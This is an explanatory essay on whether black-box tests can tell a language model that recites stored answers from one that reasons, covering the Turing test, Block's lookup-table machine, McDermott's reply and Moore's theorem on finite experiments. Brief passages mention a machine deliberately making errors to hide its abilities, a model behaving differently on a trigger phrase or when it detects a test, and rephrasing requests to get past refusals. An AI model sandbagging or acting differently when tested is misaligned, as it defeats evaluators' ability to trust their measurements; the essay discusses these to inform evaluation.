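# Can an external test tell a model that recites from a model that reasons?

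## Recordings, reasoners and tests from outside

A system can answer a question by retrieving a response stored for that exact question, or by working one out with a method that would also work for other questions. Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can tell which is happening just by asking questions, and whether the difference matters if nobody can. The argument now has practical importance because people who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, see the answers but very little of the process behind them.

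A *recording* is a system that answers by retrieving a response stored in advance for that input. The pure case is a lookup table. A *reasoner* works out its answer by a general procedure that also covers inputs it has never met. This definition doesn't require a mind, so a pocket calculator is a reasoner. An *external test*, also called a black-box or behavioural test, uses only inputs and outputs. The tester asks, reads the reply and asks again, without looking inside the system.

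Multiplication shows the contrast clearly. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so a table of all their products needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. A machine with that table answers 47 × 86 by looking up the entry, 4,042. A machine that runs long multiplication works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then adds them to get 4,042. The two machines give the same answers to all 8,100 questions. For a pair of ten-digit numbers, the table has no entry, but long multiplication just takes more steps. It needs only the products of single digits, a rule for carrying and a rule for lining up columns. A child who has memorized the times tables recites the single-digit products and reasons through the rest of the sum.

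### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit acts on another. Developers set the weights by training and do not write in a multiplication table or a multiplication procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and predicts each next word (strictly, each token, which may be a word or a piece of one). When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. Post-training then refines the model using examples of the answers developers want, people's ratings of its replies and, in mathematics and programming, automatic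 checks that reward correct answers. To reply to a question, the finished model computes a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the answer.

Training puts most of its pressure on what a model writes and very little on how the model gets there. If the training text contains "47 × 86 = 4042", a model can lower its error on that line equally well by storing it or by learning to multiply. Storing may be easier for a line that appears thousands of times, but it doesn't help with the many products that appear once or never. One model may therefore recite some answers and calculate others, and its developers won't automatically know which. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls the strategies that emerge from training "inscrutable to us,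 the model's developers".

Models can clearly act as recordings. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) simply asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to continue the first Harry Potter book and got back 76.8% and 70.3% of it nearly word for word. Most of their trials across other books and models recovered a tenth of the text or less.

### Systems between the poles

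Most real systems fall somewhere between a pure table and a pure procedure. If the table of 8,100 products lacked an entry for 47 × 86, a machine could fill the gap by averaging the neighbours, 47 × 85 = 3,995 and 47 × 87 = 4,089, to get 4,042. The answer is exactly right because products rise in equal steps along a row, but the machine has done no multiplication. It has combined stored answers with a way of exploiting similarity, which works across small gaps but fails where the neighbours are also missing.

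Language models do something comparable with text. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that their memorisation includes patching a passage together from several overlapping or similar ones in the training data, as well as word-for-word recall. A search for exact copies can miss such passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the measured probability of an exact continuation was zero, while that of a continuation within five small edits of the original was 0.86.

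Other systems use collections of rules of thumb. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of how small models multiply, cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules, each tied to a range of inputs, and that no part of the network specialises in carrying. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the researchers found that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a final 5 leave only 95. This method is neither a memorised addition table nor the procedure schools teach, the two obvious possibilities the researchers had considered. It covers far more sums than a table of the same size could, but no one could tell from the answer "95" that the model had used it.

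A general procedure can also hold over only part of its range. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers. One model saw only questions and answers. Another also saw worked steps, which the researchers gradually removed until it too had to answer straight from the question. The second model reached 100% accuracy, while the first stayed below 1%. The weaker model soon learned the first digit of the product and the last two, later learned the hundreds digit, and never learned the four digits in between. A tester who checked only the first and last digits of its answers would have found little wrong.

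*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives an example that shows more exactly where a model goes wrong. A very small model, asked to multiply 983 by 43, split the problem into six partial products and got them all right, including the zeros. It then added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its stored facts and most of its method were correct, but it could not add six numbers in a single step.

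For a system like this, asking which inputs the method works on is more useful than asking "recording or reasoner?", which is too coarse. The answer can differ between tasks within one model, and it can also depend on what else the system includes. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that do multiply long numbers correctly may be calling an outside tool, in which case an external test measures the model and the tool together.

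### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known external test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the version most researchers now run, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and tries to identify the person.

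Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing contrasted a machine that could keep answering like this with one that only played a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Follow-up questions help tell the two apart because a recording made in advance is unlikely to contain replies to them.

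Turing also saw that a machine under test might hide its method. A common claim was that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of the sample answers in his paper gives 34,957 + 70,764 as 105,621, when the correct sum is 105,721.

The pass mark people often cite for the Turing test comes from a separate prediction that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the conversation's length and the success rate as adjustable.

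Language models now do well at short Turing tests. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and found that only one participant mistook the language model for a person. More time may well expose differences that a five-minute test misses, but Temtsin used the older GPT-4, and models still passed in the San Diego group's 15-minute conversations.

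The scores are weak evidence about reasoning. GPT-4.5 reached 73% when its instructions told it to play a particular human character, and 36% without them. The instructions changed the manner of its answers but not its training. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly ahead of the 21% for GPT-4o, a far more capable model. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Telling a recording from a reasoner requires questions designed for that purpose.

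### Agreement on the questions asked, and on every question

Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* when they would give the same outputs to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a tester gives 500 two-digit products to the lookup table and to the machine that runs long multiplication, and every answer matches. The machines might still differ on a question the tester didn't ask, such as 123 × 45. But if both machines accepted only two-digit numbers, no question could separate them, because they would agree on all 8,100 possible pairs even though one looks up its answers and the other calculates them.

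People arguing about language models often confuse these situations. Someone who says that a model's high score may come from stored answers is criticising the choice of questions, and a tester can respond by choosing better ones. Someone who says that a model could answer every possible question perfectly and still not reason is making a claim about what reasoning is. No test result bears on that claim, because anyone who makes it already grants that the model could pass every test.

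Turing gives an example of a difference that outside observation does not normally reveal. Some computers make random choices with the electronic equivalent of a die. Others can produce a similar effect by reading off the digits of π, which are fixed. Whether this internal difference should matter when the outputs are the same is a philosophical question.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a whole conversation by looking up stored replies. His argument requires only that such a machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. Someone judging an actual model, though, has to ask whether the table would fit in it. A table of two-digit products fits easily. Its 8,100 entries take at most 14 bits each, or 113,400 bits in all, which is less than the roughly 165,000 bits Turing gave as the storage of the Manchester computer of his day. A table for ten-digit numbers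 would be far too large for any existing language model.

### Who needs an answer

A hospital or software firm that wants to use a model for new work has to guess from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, how it will perform on cases that are in no benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that systems with strong scores often were not dependably useful. Recitation is only one possible cause of this gap, since a benchmark can also measure the wrong thing.

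Chess separates recall from reasoning more cleanly, because a player can recall well-known positions but has to find a move in new ones. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models that answered without intermediate reasoning fell to the level of random play where relevant earlier examples were sparse. A buyer who had seen only their moves in familiar openings would have badly overestimated them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that benchmark gains may partly reflect a growing stock of similar training text, and that recognising this could prevent overconfidence about new tasks. It also warns against the opposite mistake of reading the result as a debunking of what models can do, which could make people complacent.

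Safety evaluators face the same uncertainty with more at stake. A model may refuse every dangerous request on a test list because it has learned what makes a request dangerous, or because it has learned to refuse requests worded like those, and the results would be identical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request. This suggests that some refusals depend on the wording. The uncertainty also extends to dangerous knowledge. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A model that can work out why an attempt failed and what to change would help a novice considerably more than one that only repeats published passages, which is roughly as useful as a library. A test made up of textbook questions might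 give both models the same score.

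## Decide whether a difference that no test could show is a difference

The lookup table and the machine that runs long multiplication give the same answer to every question they accept, but anyone who opens them can see that they work differently. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters to intelligence. They use "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, which slow and quick pupils have equally.

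### The argument from indistinguishability

Take a recording and a reasoner that are behaviourally equivalent. The argument that they do not differ in intelligence runs as follows.

1. Claims about minds answer to evidence. If one system thinks and another does not, some possible observation must count in favour of saying so.
2. Behaviour is the only evidence about whether a system thinks. It includes what the system would do in situations that never arise.
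3. The recording and the reasoner would behave alike in every situation.
4. Therefore no possible observation favours saying that one thinks and the other does not, and there is nothing to disagree about.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. A philosopher could deny that evidence can always settle claims about minds, and hold that two systems may differ even if nobody could ever find out. A less drastic objection is that behaviour is not the only evidence. On that view, we could discover the difference between a recording and a reasoner, though not by asking questions.

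The multiplying machines give a reason to doubt the restriction to behaviour. Suppose an engineer widens the input of both machines to take three-digit numbers. Only the machine that calculates can answer the new questions. No question to the original machines would have revealed this, but the engineer could have predicted it by looking inside them. A defender of the argument could count what a machine would do after an alteration as behaviour, but "behaviour" would then include facts about how the machine is built, and the two machines would no longer behave alike in every situation.

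### From a replaced question to a definition

Some people who rely on indistinguishability claim more than others, and Turing claimed fairly little. He offered the imitation game in place of a question he thought meaningless, and he did not say that thinking consists in playing it well. He granted that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still lose the game because it thinks so differently from a person. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing said that his question was not the same as "Do machines think?" but seemed near enough for present purposes. On this reading, Turing can leave open whether systems that no test could tell apart might still differ, because he needs to claim only that his question is the more useful one to work on.

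According to *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026), Turing decided what counts as evidence of intelligence, and the people who built later benchmarks inherited that decision without arguing for it. Anyone who concludes from a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark that the model reasons is also relying on that decision.

Operationalism defines a concept by the test for it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept is nothing more than the set of operations that measure it, so that length is what rulers measure. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring similarly wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this makes the test infallible. If being intelligent just means passing the Turing test, nobody can sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so because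 of an unrelated fault.

Human judges make mistakes. Block's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with only about 200 lines of code. It responded to the highest-ranked key word it found. "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered one of its "father" replies, such as a question about what else comes to mind when the user thinks of him. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier sentence containing "my" or give a stock remark. Yet the secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judges are. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

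A behaviourist can avoid these problems by dropping the judge, and Block built the strongest version of that view he could before attacking it. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could say which replies are sensible without bringing in minds. On this view, conversational intelligence is a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, including remarks that nobody ever will. One test result doesn't prove whether a system has this disposition, because the system might pass by luck or fail on a bad day. Block then changed "disposition" to "capacity", because a paralysed person, or a clever one who prefers to look stupid, has no disposition to answer sensibly but still has the capacity.

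The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that if a Martian learned a human language, or a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit either with an implicit grasp of how the language's words get their meaning. We would have as much right to do so as we have with a human speaker, even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. Dummett did not propose this as a test. Block took him to mean that internal processing matters only so far as it affects actual or potential behaviour.

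### How we judge other people

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing answered that, by this standard, you could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. Since nobody can live by that standard, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most people who raised Jefferson's objection to give it up rather than doubt their neighbours, and then to accept his test.

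This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. Konigsberg argues, however, that it treats two very unequal bodies of evidence as equal. When someone says they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system that carries pain signals, that they learned the word "pain" during a childhood in which they sometimes felt it, that they belong to a species in which pain helps survival, and that their body can suffer the injury they describe. Each of these facts is independent evidence that they are in pain. None of them holds for a machine, so what it says is the only evidence we have.

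Konigsberg is right to reject the premise that behaviour is our only evidence about one another. The implications for machines are less clear. The other evidence, which machines lack, would have supported the view that a machine thinks, but its absence does not show that the machine doesn't. A human body and ancestry can't be required either, because Dummett's Martian would then fail however well it talked. Information about how the machine reaches its answers would be more relevant, and Konigsberg wants that too. He points out that a correct answer to a maths problem might come from breaking the problem into parts, recalling a near-identical one or exploiting a quirk in the wording.

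Psychologists have faced the same difficulty with people, whose thinking they also cannot observe directly. In an experiment published in 1971, one of Konigsberg's examples, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block structures and asked whether both depicted the same object at different angles. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees. People comparing lists of features would have had no reason to take longer over larger angles, so the researchers concluded that participants were rotating a mental image, which they could not have learned from the accuracy of the answers alone.

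The experiment shows that behaviour can be evidence of something beyond behaviour. It does not help distinguish two systems that behave alike in every respect, because response times are behaviour too and a recording can include them. McDermott's version of the stored conversation lists a time in milliseconds for every character, so a machine imitating someone's aunt would pause longer over 40,803 divided by 203 than over 347 plus 702. Some of Konigsberg's other evidence has the same limit. He describes researchers who added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems and saw models' scores fall. He counts this as going beyond behavioural evaluation, but the researchers looked only at inputs and outputs. Better questions like theirs can show that two systems are not behaviourally equivalent.

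### Block's machine

By 1981 most philosophers had given up behaviourist accounts of pain. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can just as easily imagine actors who show pain but feel none. This kind of counterexample doesn't obviously work for intelligence, because a system that could pretend to be intelligent through every possible conversation would seem to need intelligence to do it. Block set out to describe an unintelligent system that could do it.

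His machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though far too large for the machine ever to exist. Most of them are gibberish. Block calls a conversation a "sensible string" if at least one party always makes a reasonable contribution. Choosing the sensible strings takes judgement, because a nonsensical reply is sensible when the conversation opens with a request for nonsense. A large and clever team lists all the sensible strings and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team writes them in the voice of one definite person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, sitting at a teletype and answering silly questions at her nephew's request.

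The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences in that order, picks one and types out its fourth. In McDermott's illustration, the judge remarks that it is sunny, and the machine retrieves a reply that the forecast was for rain. The judge admits to lying, and the machine finds a conversation that opens with exactly those remarks, in which Bertha then guesses that she has passed the first part of the test. The machine matches strings of letters throughout and never considers the weather or the judge's honesty.

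The tape covers every remark the judge could make, so the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything and counts as intelligent under the behaviourist definition. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He concluded that the definition is wrong and that *psychologism*, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, is right. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, even if one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all.

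A behaviourist might say that the machine is only a channel for its programmers' intelligence, like a two-way radio with a clever person at the other end, and so never had the capacity to reply itself. Block agrees that both devices are conduits, but points out that a radio gives sensible replies only because someone hears the question and thinks of an answer. The programmers of the table machine never receive the judge's questions, and the machine would go on answering if they were all dead. So the machine itself has the capacity to reply, even though the intelligence is its programmers'.

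Psychologism, which holds that internal processing matters to intelligence, allows that Dummett's Martians are intelligent even if their minds work differently from ours. Block imagines that humans and Martians trade, read each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then psychologists discover that the two species think differently. One might reason directly with sentences of its everyday language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation, which makes the rules of inference simpler but adds the work of translating. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism doesn't require that conclusion, because it rules out at least one kind of processing, the kind in his machine, without holding that only one kind can produce intelligent behaviour.

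### Block's objections to himself

Despite his remark about the programmers, Block thinks a machine's intelligence can be its own rather than theirs. If people ever build an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. What the machine does with these will be its own work, just as our intelligence is our own although our parents had a good deal to do with it. In the table machine, by contrast, someone thought of each reply, so if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers came up with it.

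Jones's pun suggests that it is useful to ask whether someone else had already composed a particular reply from a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro continues a Harry Potter book almost word for word, the answer is yes, and any wit in the text is J. K. Rowling's. The question is harder to answer when the model multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because people wrote its tape. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the tape.

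A critic may also complain that Block has given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, and he has added a condition about what happens inside them. He answers with a story about a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so in effect the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking that Jones is a genius, without changing what "genius" means. Block says the philosopher Georges Rey told him that the story is true.

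The story does show that, under our ordinary concept of intelligence, excellent performance can mislead. It is less convincing as a parallel to the table, because a behaviourist can say that Jones lacks the capacity to play brilliant chess. He would be lost against Anna alone, so a better test would expose him. Jones also resembles the radio more than the tape, since the grandmasters see the position before they respond to it. For a system that no test could expose, the argument has to rest on Block's claim that its processing is too elementary.

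He admits that he cannot say much about what would be enough for intelligence. He says it needs a certain "richness" of information processing, which perhaps involves applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He defends leaving it there by analogy with definitions of life. If a definition implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. The analogy is fair for cases on which everyone agrees, but it doesn't help us judge most language models, which are neither lookup tables nor obviously rich in their processing.

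Block isn't sure how he would respond if human beings turned out to work the same way as the machine. If "intelligence" simply refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent too. But he thinks this possibility threatens his position about as much as the question "What if you turned out to be God?" threatens an atheist, who can agree that God would exist in that case and remain an atheist. A reader who has just thought of an objection to a passage in Block's paper has good evidence that we don't work like the machine. If we did, someone would have to have written down both the passage and the objection long ago and put them in the reader's brain.

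### A table compiled from a thinking program

McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears about Block's machine agrees with Block's verdict, but he thinks they have not considered carefully enough what the table could be.

McDermott's doubts about the table begin with the team that writes it. If an actor takes the test live, pretending to be Aunt Bertha, the judge is talking to a person. Now suppose that a crowd of actors records a reply to every remark the judge might make next, and the judge hears the one that fits. This only adds a short delay. The crowd could work two remarks ahead, or three, or finish every possible conversation before the test starts. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors. He therefore disqualifies any table that thinking beings wrote by acting out the conversations, because it merely passes on their thoughts.

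He then describes another way of making one. If cognitive science succeeds in explaining everything about the mind except conscious experience as computation, there could be a program that models Aunt Bertha accurately and has the beliefs and intentions she would have. The program would repeat a cycle of reading the judge's remark, reacting to it based on its beliefs, updating those beliefs and waiting for the next remark. A compiler, a program that translates other programs and often rewrites them to run faster, could turn this program into a table as follows.

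1. It adds a clock. Each remark takes the judge some minimum time to type, so only a limited number of cycles can fit into the hour.
2. It replaces the instruction to read a remark and react with a separate branch for every possible remark. One branch now says that if the judge types "Looks like rain", the program should react to "Looks like rain".
3. It works out each reaction in advance. Within a branch, the remark and Bertha's current beliefs are both fixed, so the compiler can run the reaction straight away and keep only the result, such as "My garden can use it." If the reaction includes a random choice, the compiler makes that now as well.
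4. It does the same to the next cycle in every branch, using the updated beliefs, and continues until each branch runs out of time.
5. It rearranges the branches into one long list that gives a reply for every conversation so far.

The list is equivalent to Block's table. Bertha's beliefs no longer appear as separate items. The program originally stored the fact that her husband's name is Herb, but now that fact appears only as the reply "Herb" in an enormous number of entries. Compilers already make changes like these on a small scale to speed up programs. No step changes the replies the program would give anyone within the hour.

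The same procedure turns the machine that runs long multiplication into the lookup table. The compiler creates a separate branch for each of the machine's 8,100 questions, carries out the multiplication once in each branch, and replaces the working with the answer. In the branch for 47 × 86, for example, it leaves only 4,042.

McDermott asks at which step of compilation the program would lose its intelligence. If the original Bertha had a doctorate in mathematics, the compiled version can discuss mathematics just as well. He finds no plausible step, and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table. He thinks we resist this conclusion because we picture a clerk who looks up replies without understanding them, and we mistake the clerk for the whole system. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had compared the table to someone who can find square roots only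 by looking them up. McDermott replies that we should compare a person with the table as a whole. The table can be in a state that corresponds to Bertha's remembering three arithmetic problems, because its later replies depend on those problems in the right way, but it is never in a state that corresponds to remembering that it looked something up.

The weak point is the move from "no step makes the difference" to "there is no difference". No single day turns a child into an adult, but children and adults still differ. One of the steps also looks important, because in it the compiler does all the work of reacting before anyone has asked a question. We could naturally say that the multiplication happened while the compiler was running and that the finished table only stores the results. McDermott needs a reason to reject that description other than the outputs staying the same, which Block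 already accepts.

McDermott rules out tables that thinking beings produced by acting out the conversations, and this causes a further problem. He describes the compiler's transformations as mindless, but the compiler has to run Bertha's reactions to a conversation to find out what she would say in it. If running the program is enough for thought, as McDermott assumes, then the compiler has taken a thinking Bertha through every possible conversation and recorded what she said, which is hard to distinguish from using the crowd of actors he ruled out.

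Block would also question the starting point. He describes a robot double whose computer contains a description of your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the computer deduces from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot gives that answer. Block thinks it is far from obvious that deducing what you would think is the same as thinking it. A small person inside the robot who knew only Chinese could do the same job with a manual and never understand the question. Block accepts that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, as long as their states affect one another the way ours do. A model of Aunt Bertha might qualify, but accurate replies alone would not show that it does.

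McDermott rejects the premise that a lookup table is obviously too simple to be intelligent. He can claim at most that Block cannot take this premise for granted, but that is enough to damage Block's argument, because Block's only evidence is his judgement that the table is not intelligent. McDermott has not shown that behaviour alone settles whether a system is intelligent, because his case for the table depends on the fact that it was derived from a program that already had the right internal organisation.

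### What the machine does and where its replies came from

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He argues that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says there may be "chaos inside" so far as psychology is concerned.

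For this to work, Ben-Yami has to deny that the machine behaves as an intelligent speaker does, even though it types the same words. A behaviourist could defend that by counting more than the text as behaviour. People who speak a language also use it to follow directions, describe what is in front of them and ask for the salt, and a machine on a teletype does none of this. But Block had already extended his example to cover such cases. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of sequences that can occur in a given time is also finite, and programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence. The resulting robot would act like a person in every situation and still run on a lookup table. Ben-Yami therefore has to find some remaining difference in behaviour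 between the robot and a person, or accept that the robot is intelligent.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, asks where the table came from. He is writing about consciousness, and his "GLUT" is a giant lookup table that makes a body talk and act like a conscious human being. Hardly any possible table would do this, so something has to explain how anyone came to have one that does. The obvious explanation is that someone computed it from a complete description of a human brain. The table is then like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the line. Yudkowsky adds that the computation would have created vast numbers of human beings, some of them in extreme pain, the same worry that McDermott's compiler raises.

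If someone instead generated tables at random and picked one that sounded human, Yudkowsky says, whatever did the picking was probably conscious. If a philosopher insists that the right table turned up by pure chance, Yudkowsky says the philosopher's own mind chose it by writing it into the story. If it really did happen by chance, he thinks the table would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs, or "even a GLUT would be conscious". That last reason assumes that a table can't be conscious, which is what it is meant to prove, and one reader commented that he had no problem with a conscious table.

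Block and Yudkowsky both deny that behaviour is all that matters, but Block also considers the processing, while Yudkowsky considers the table's history. They agree about a table that arose by accident, so that case cannot decide between them. A richly organised program that arose by accident would decide between them, because Block's account lets it count as intelligent, while an account that relied on origin alone would not.

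Origin matters in a more modest way for chatbots. Yudkowsky observes that if a program remixes what people have written about consciousness, the original writers were conscious, whether or not the program is. A language model's fluent description of its inner life is therefore weak evidence that it has one, since such descriptions are common in its training text. That text also contains many explanations that begin by stating what is given and end with "therefore", so producing one is likewise weak evidence that the model reasoned.

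None of the replies to Block fully restores the original argument. McDermott makes Block's verdict on the table less certain, Ben-Yami has not yet explained how the robot's behaviour falls short, and Yudkowsky agrees with Block that inputs and outputs are not enough. Psychologism remains a reasonable position, but it rests on a judgement about an extreme case and leaves open how much processing is enough. If two models always gave the same answers, the dispute would not matter to a hospital choosing between them, because both would do the job equally well. But Konigsberg points out that the mechanism still matters once people use a system in untested conditions.

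### The same dispute about consciousness

In the science of consciousness, whether researchers judge a system by its behaviour or its mechanism affects which theories they can test. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts act on one another. According to the theory, a network with suitable loops can be conscious, but one whose signals travel only from input to output cannot.

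In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection they called the unfolding argument. If a network with loops runs for a fixed number of steps, an engineer can replace it with a network without loops by copying its parts once for each step and connecting each copy to the next. This is close to what McDermott's compiler does to Aunt Bertha. The new network is much larger but gives the same output for every input. If the original outputs "I see red", the unfolded copy does too.

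Researchers test theories of consciousness by comparing their predictions with what subjects report, and reports are outputs. Doerig and colleagues concluded that a theory of this kind is either false or untestable. If researchers accept the unfolded network's reports as they accept anyone else's, the theory is false, because it says that the network has no experience. If they set those reports aside because of how the network is built, they are using the theory to decide which evidence counts, so no experiment could contradict it. Brain scans don't solve this problem, because researchers relied on reports to learn which brain activity goes with consciousness.

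Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the argument assumes the kind of functionalism or behaviourism that the theory rejects. A defender of the theory can also borrow Konigsberg's point about other people. Researchers can test the theory on healthy human adults, whose reports they have independent reasons to trust, and apply it to stranger systems only if it does well there. Scientists usually extend theories this way to cases they cannot check directly. But this means that when the theory implies that an unfolded network feels nothing, no report from the network can confirm or refute that implication.

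Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in 2021 that the difficulty applies well beyond integrated information theory. If a theory predicts experience from a system's internal workings, and researchers infer experience from reports, then someone can change the workings while keeping the reports the same. The prediction changes but the inference does not, so the two will disagree in some cases. A theory that defines consciousness by reports avoids this problem, but its predictions can never disagree with a report, so it is as impossible to refute as Boring's definition of intelligence.

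## Work out what a finite set of questions can prove

Block, McDermott and their critics argue about systems that would give the same answers to every possible question. A tester can ask only some of those questions. If the tester knows nothing else about a system, no finite list of answers can establish how it will answer the next question. But if the tester knows roughly how much the system can store, a few well-chosen questions can rule out a pure recording.

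### Why a finite test cannot identify an unknown machine

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that an experimenter can examine only by feeding in inputs and noting the outputs. Such a machine has a finite number of *states*. Its state is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it does next, such as the number a calculator is holding. Fixed rules determine the machine's output and next state for each state and input. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently in some further experiment.

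The other machine is easy to construct.

1. Find the longest run of inputs in the experiment and call its length k.
2. Copy the original machine and add a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each input.
3. Until the counter reaches k, make the copy follow the original's rules.
4. After that, make it follow different ones.

The copy gives the same outputs as the original throughout the experiment, and a different output to input k + 1.

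Suppose a machine answers 500 multiplication questions correctly. The results are equally consistent with a machine that always multiplies and one that multiplies 500 times, then answers 0 from then on. One more question would expose the second machine, but not one that stops multiplying after 501. Keeping count of the questions needs little memory. Counting to 500 takes 9 bits and counting to a billion takes 30, so a machine needs only 21 more bits to pass a test with two million times as many questions.

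Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains the result to mean that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Scientists can still build a model of the machine from their observations and test its predictions, but they can't treat the model as complete. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) points out that machines with hidden counters, such as alarm clocks and time bombs, are ordinary.

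A language model usually starts every conversation from the same state, so it can't count a tester's questions if the tester opens a new conversation for each one. Moore's point still applies, because the copy could instead answer wrongly only when a question contains a particular phrase that the tester never used, or respond to signs of a test. The developer might also replace the model after the test.

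### What a limit on the number of states gives back

The counting copy has more states than the original. If the original has 8 states and the experiment runs for 500 inputs, the copy in this construction has 8 × 501 = 4,008 states. A tester who knew that the machine being tested had at most 100 states could rule out the copy.

Moore also proved that if two machines have at most n states each and give the same outputs for every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs, they will give the same outputs for input sequences of any length.

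1. Take all the states of both machines, at most 2n of them, and put them in a single group.
2. Split the group so that two states stay together only if they give the same output to every single input. Then split again, keeping states together only if they give the same outputs to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on.
3. If a round splits nothing, no later round will. Whether two states separate in the next round depends only on the groups that their successor states belong to, and those groups have stopped changing.
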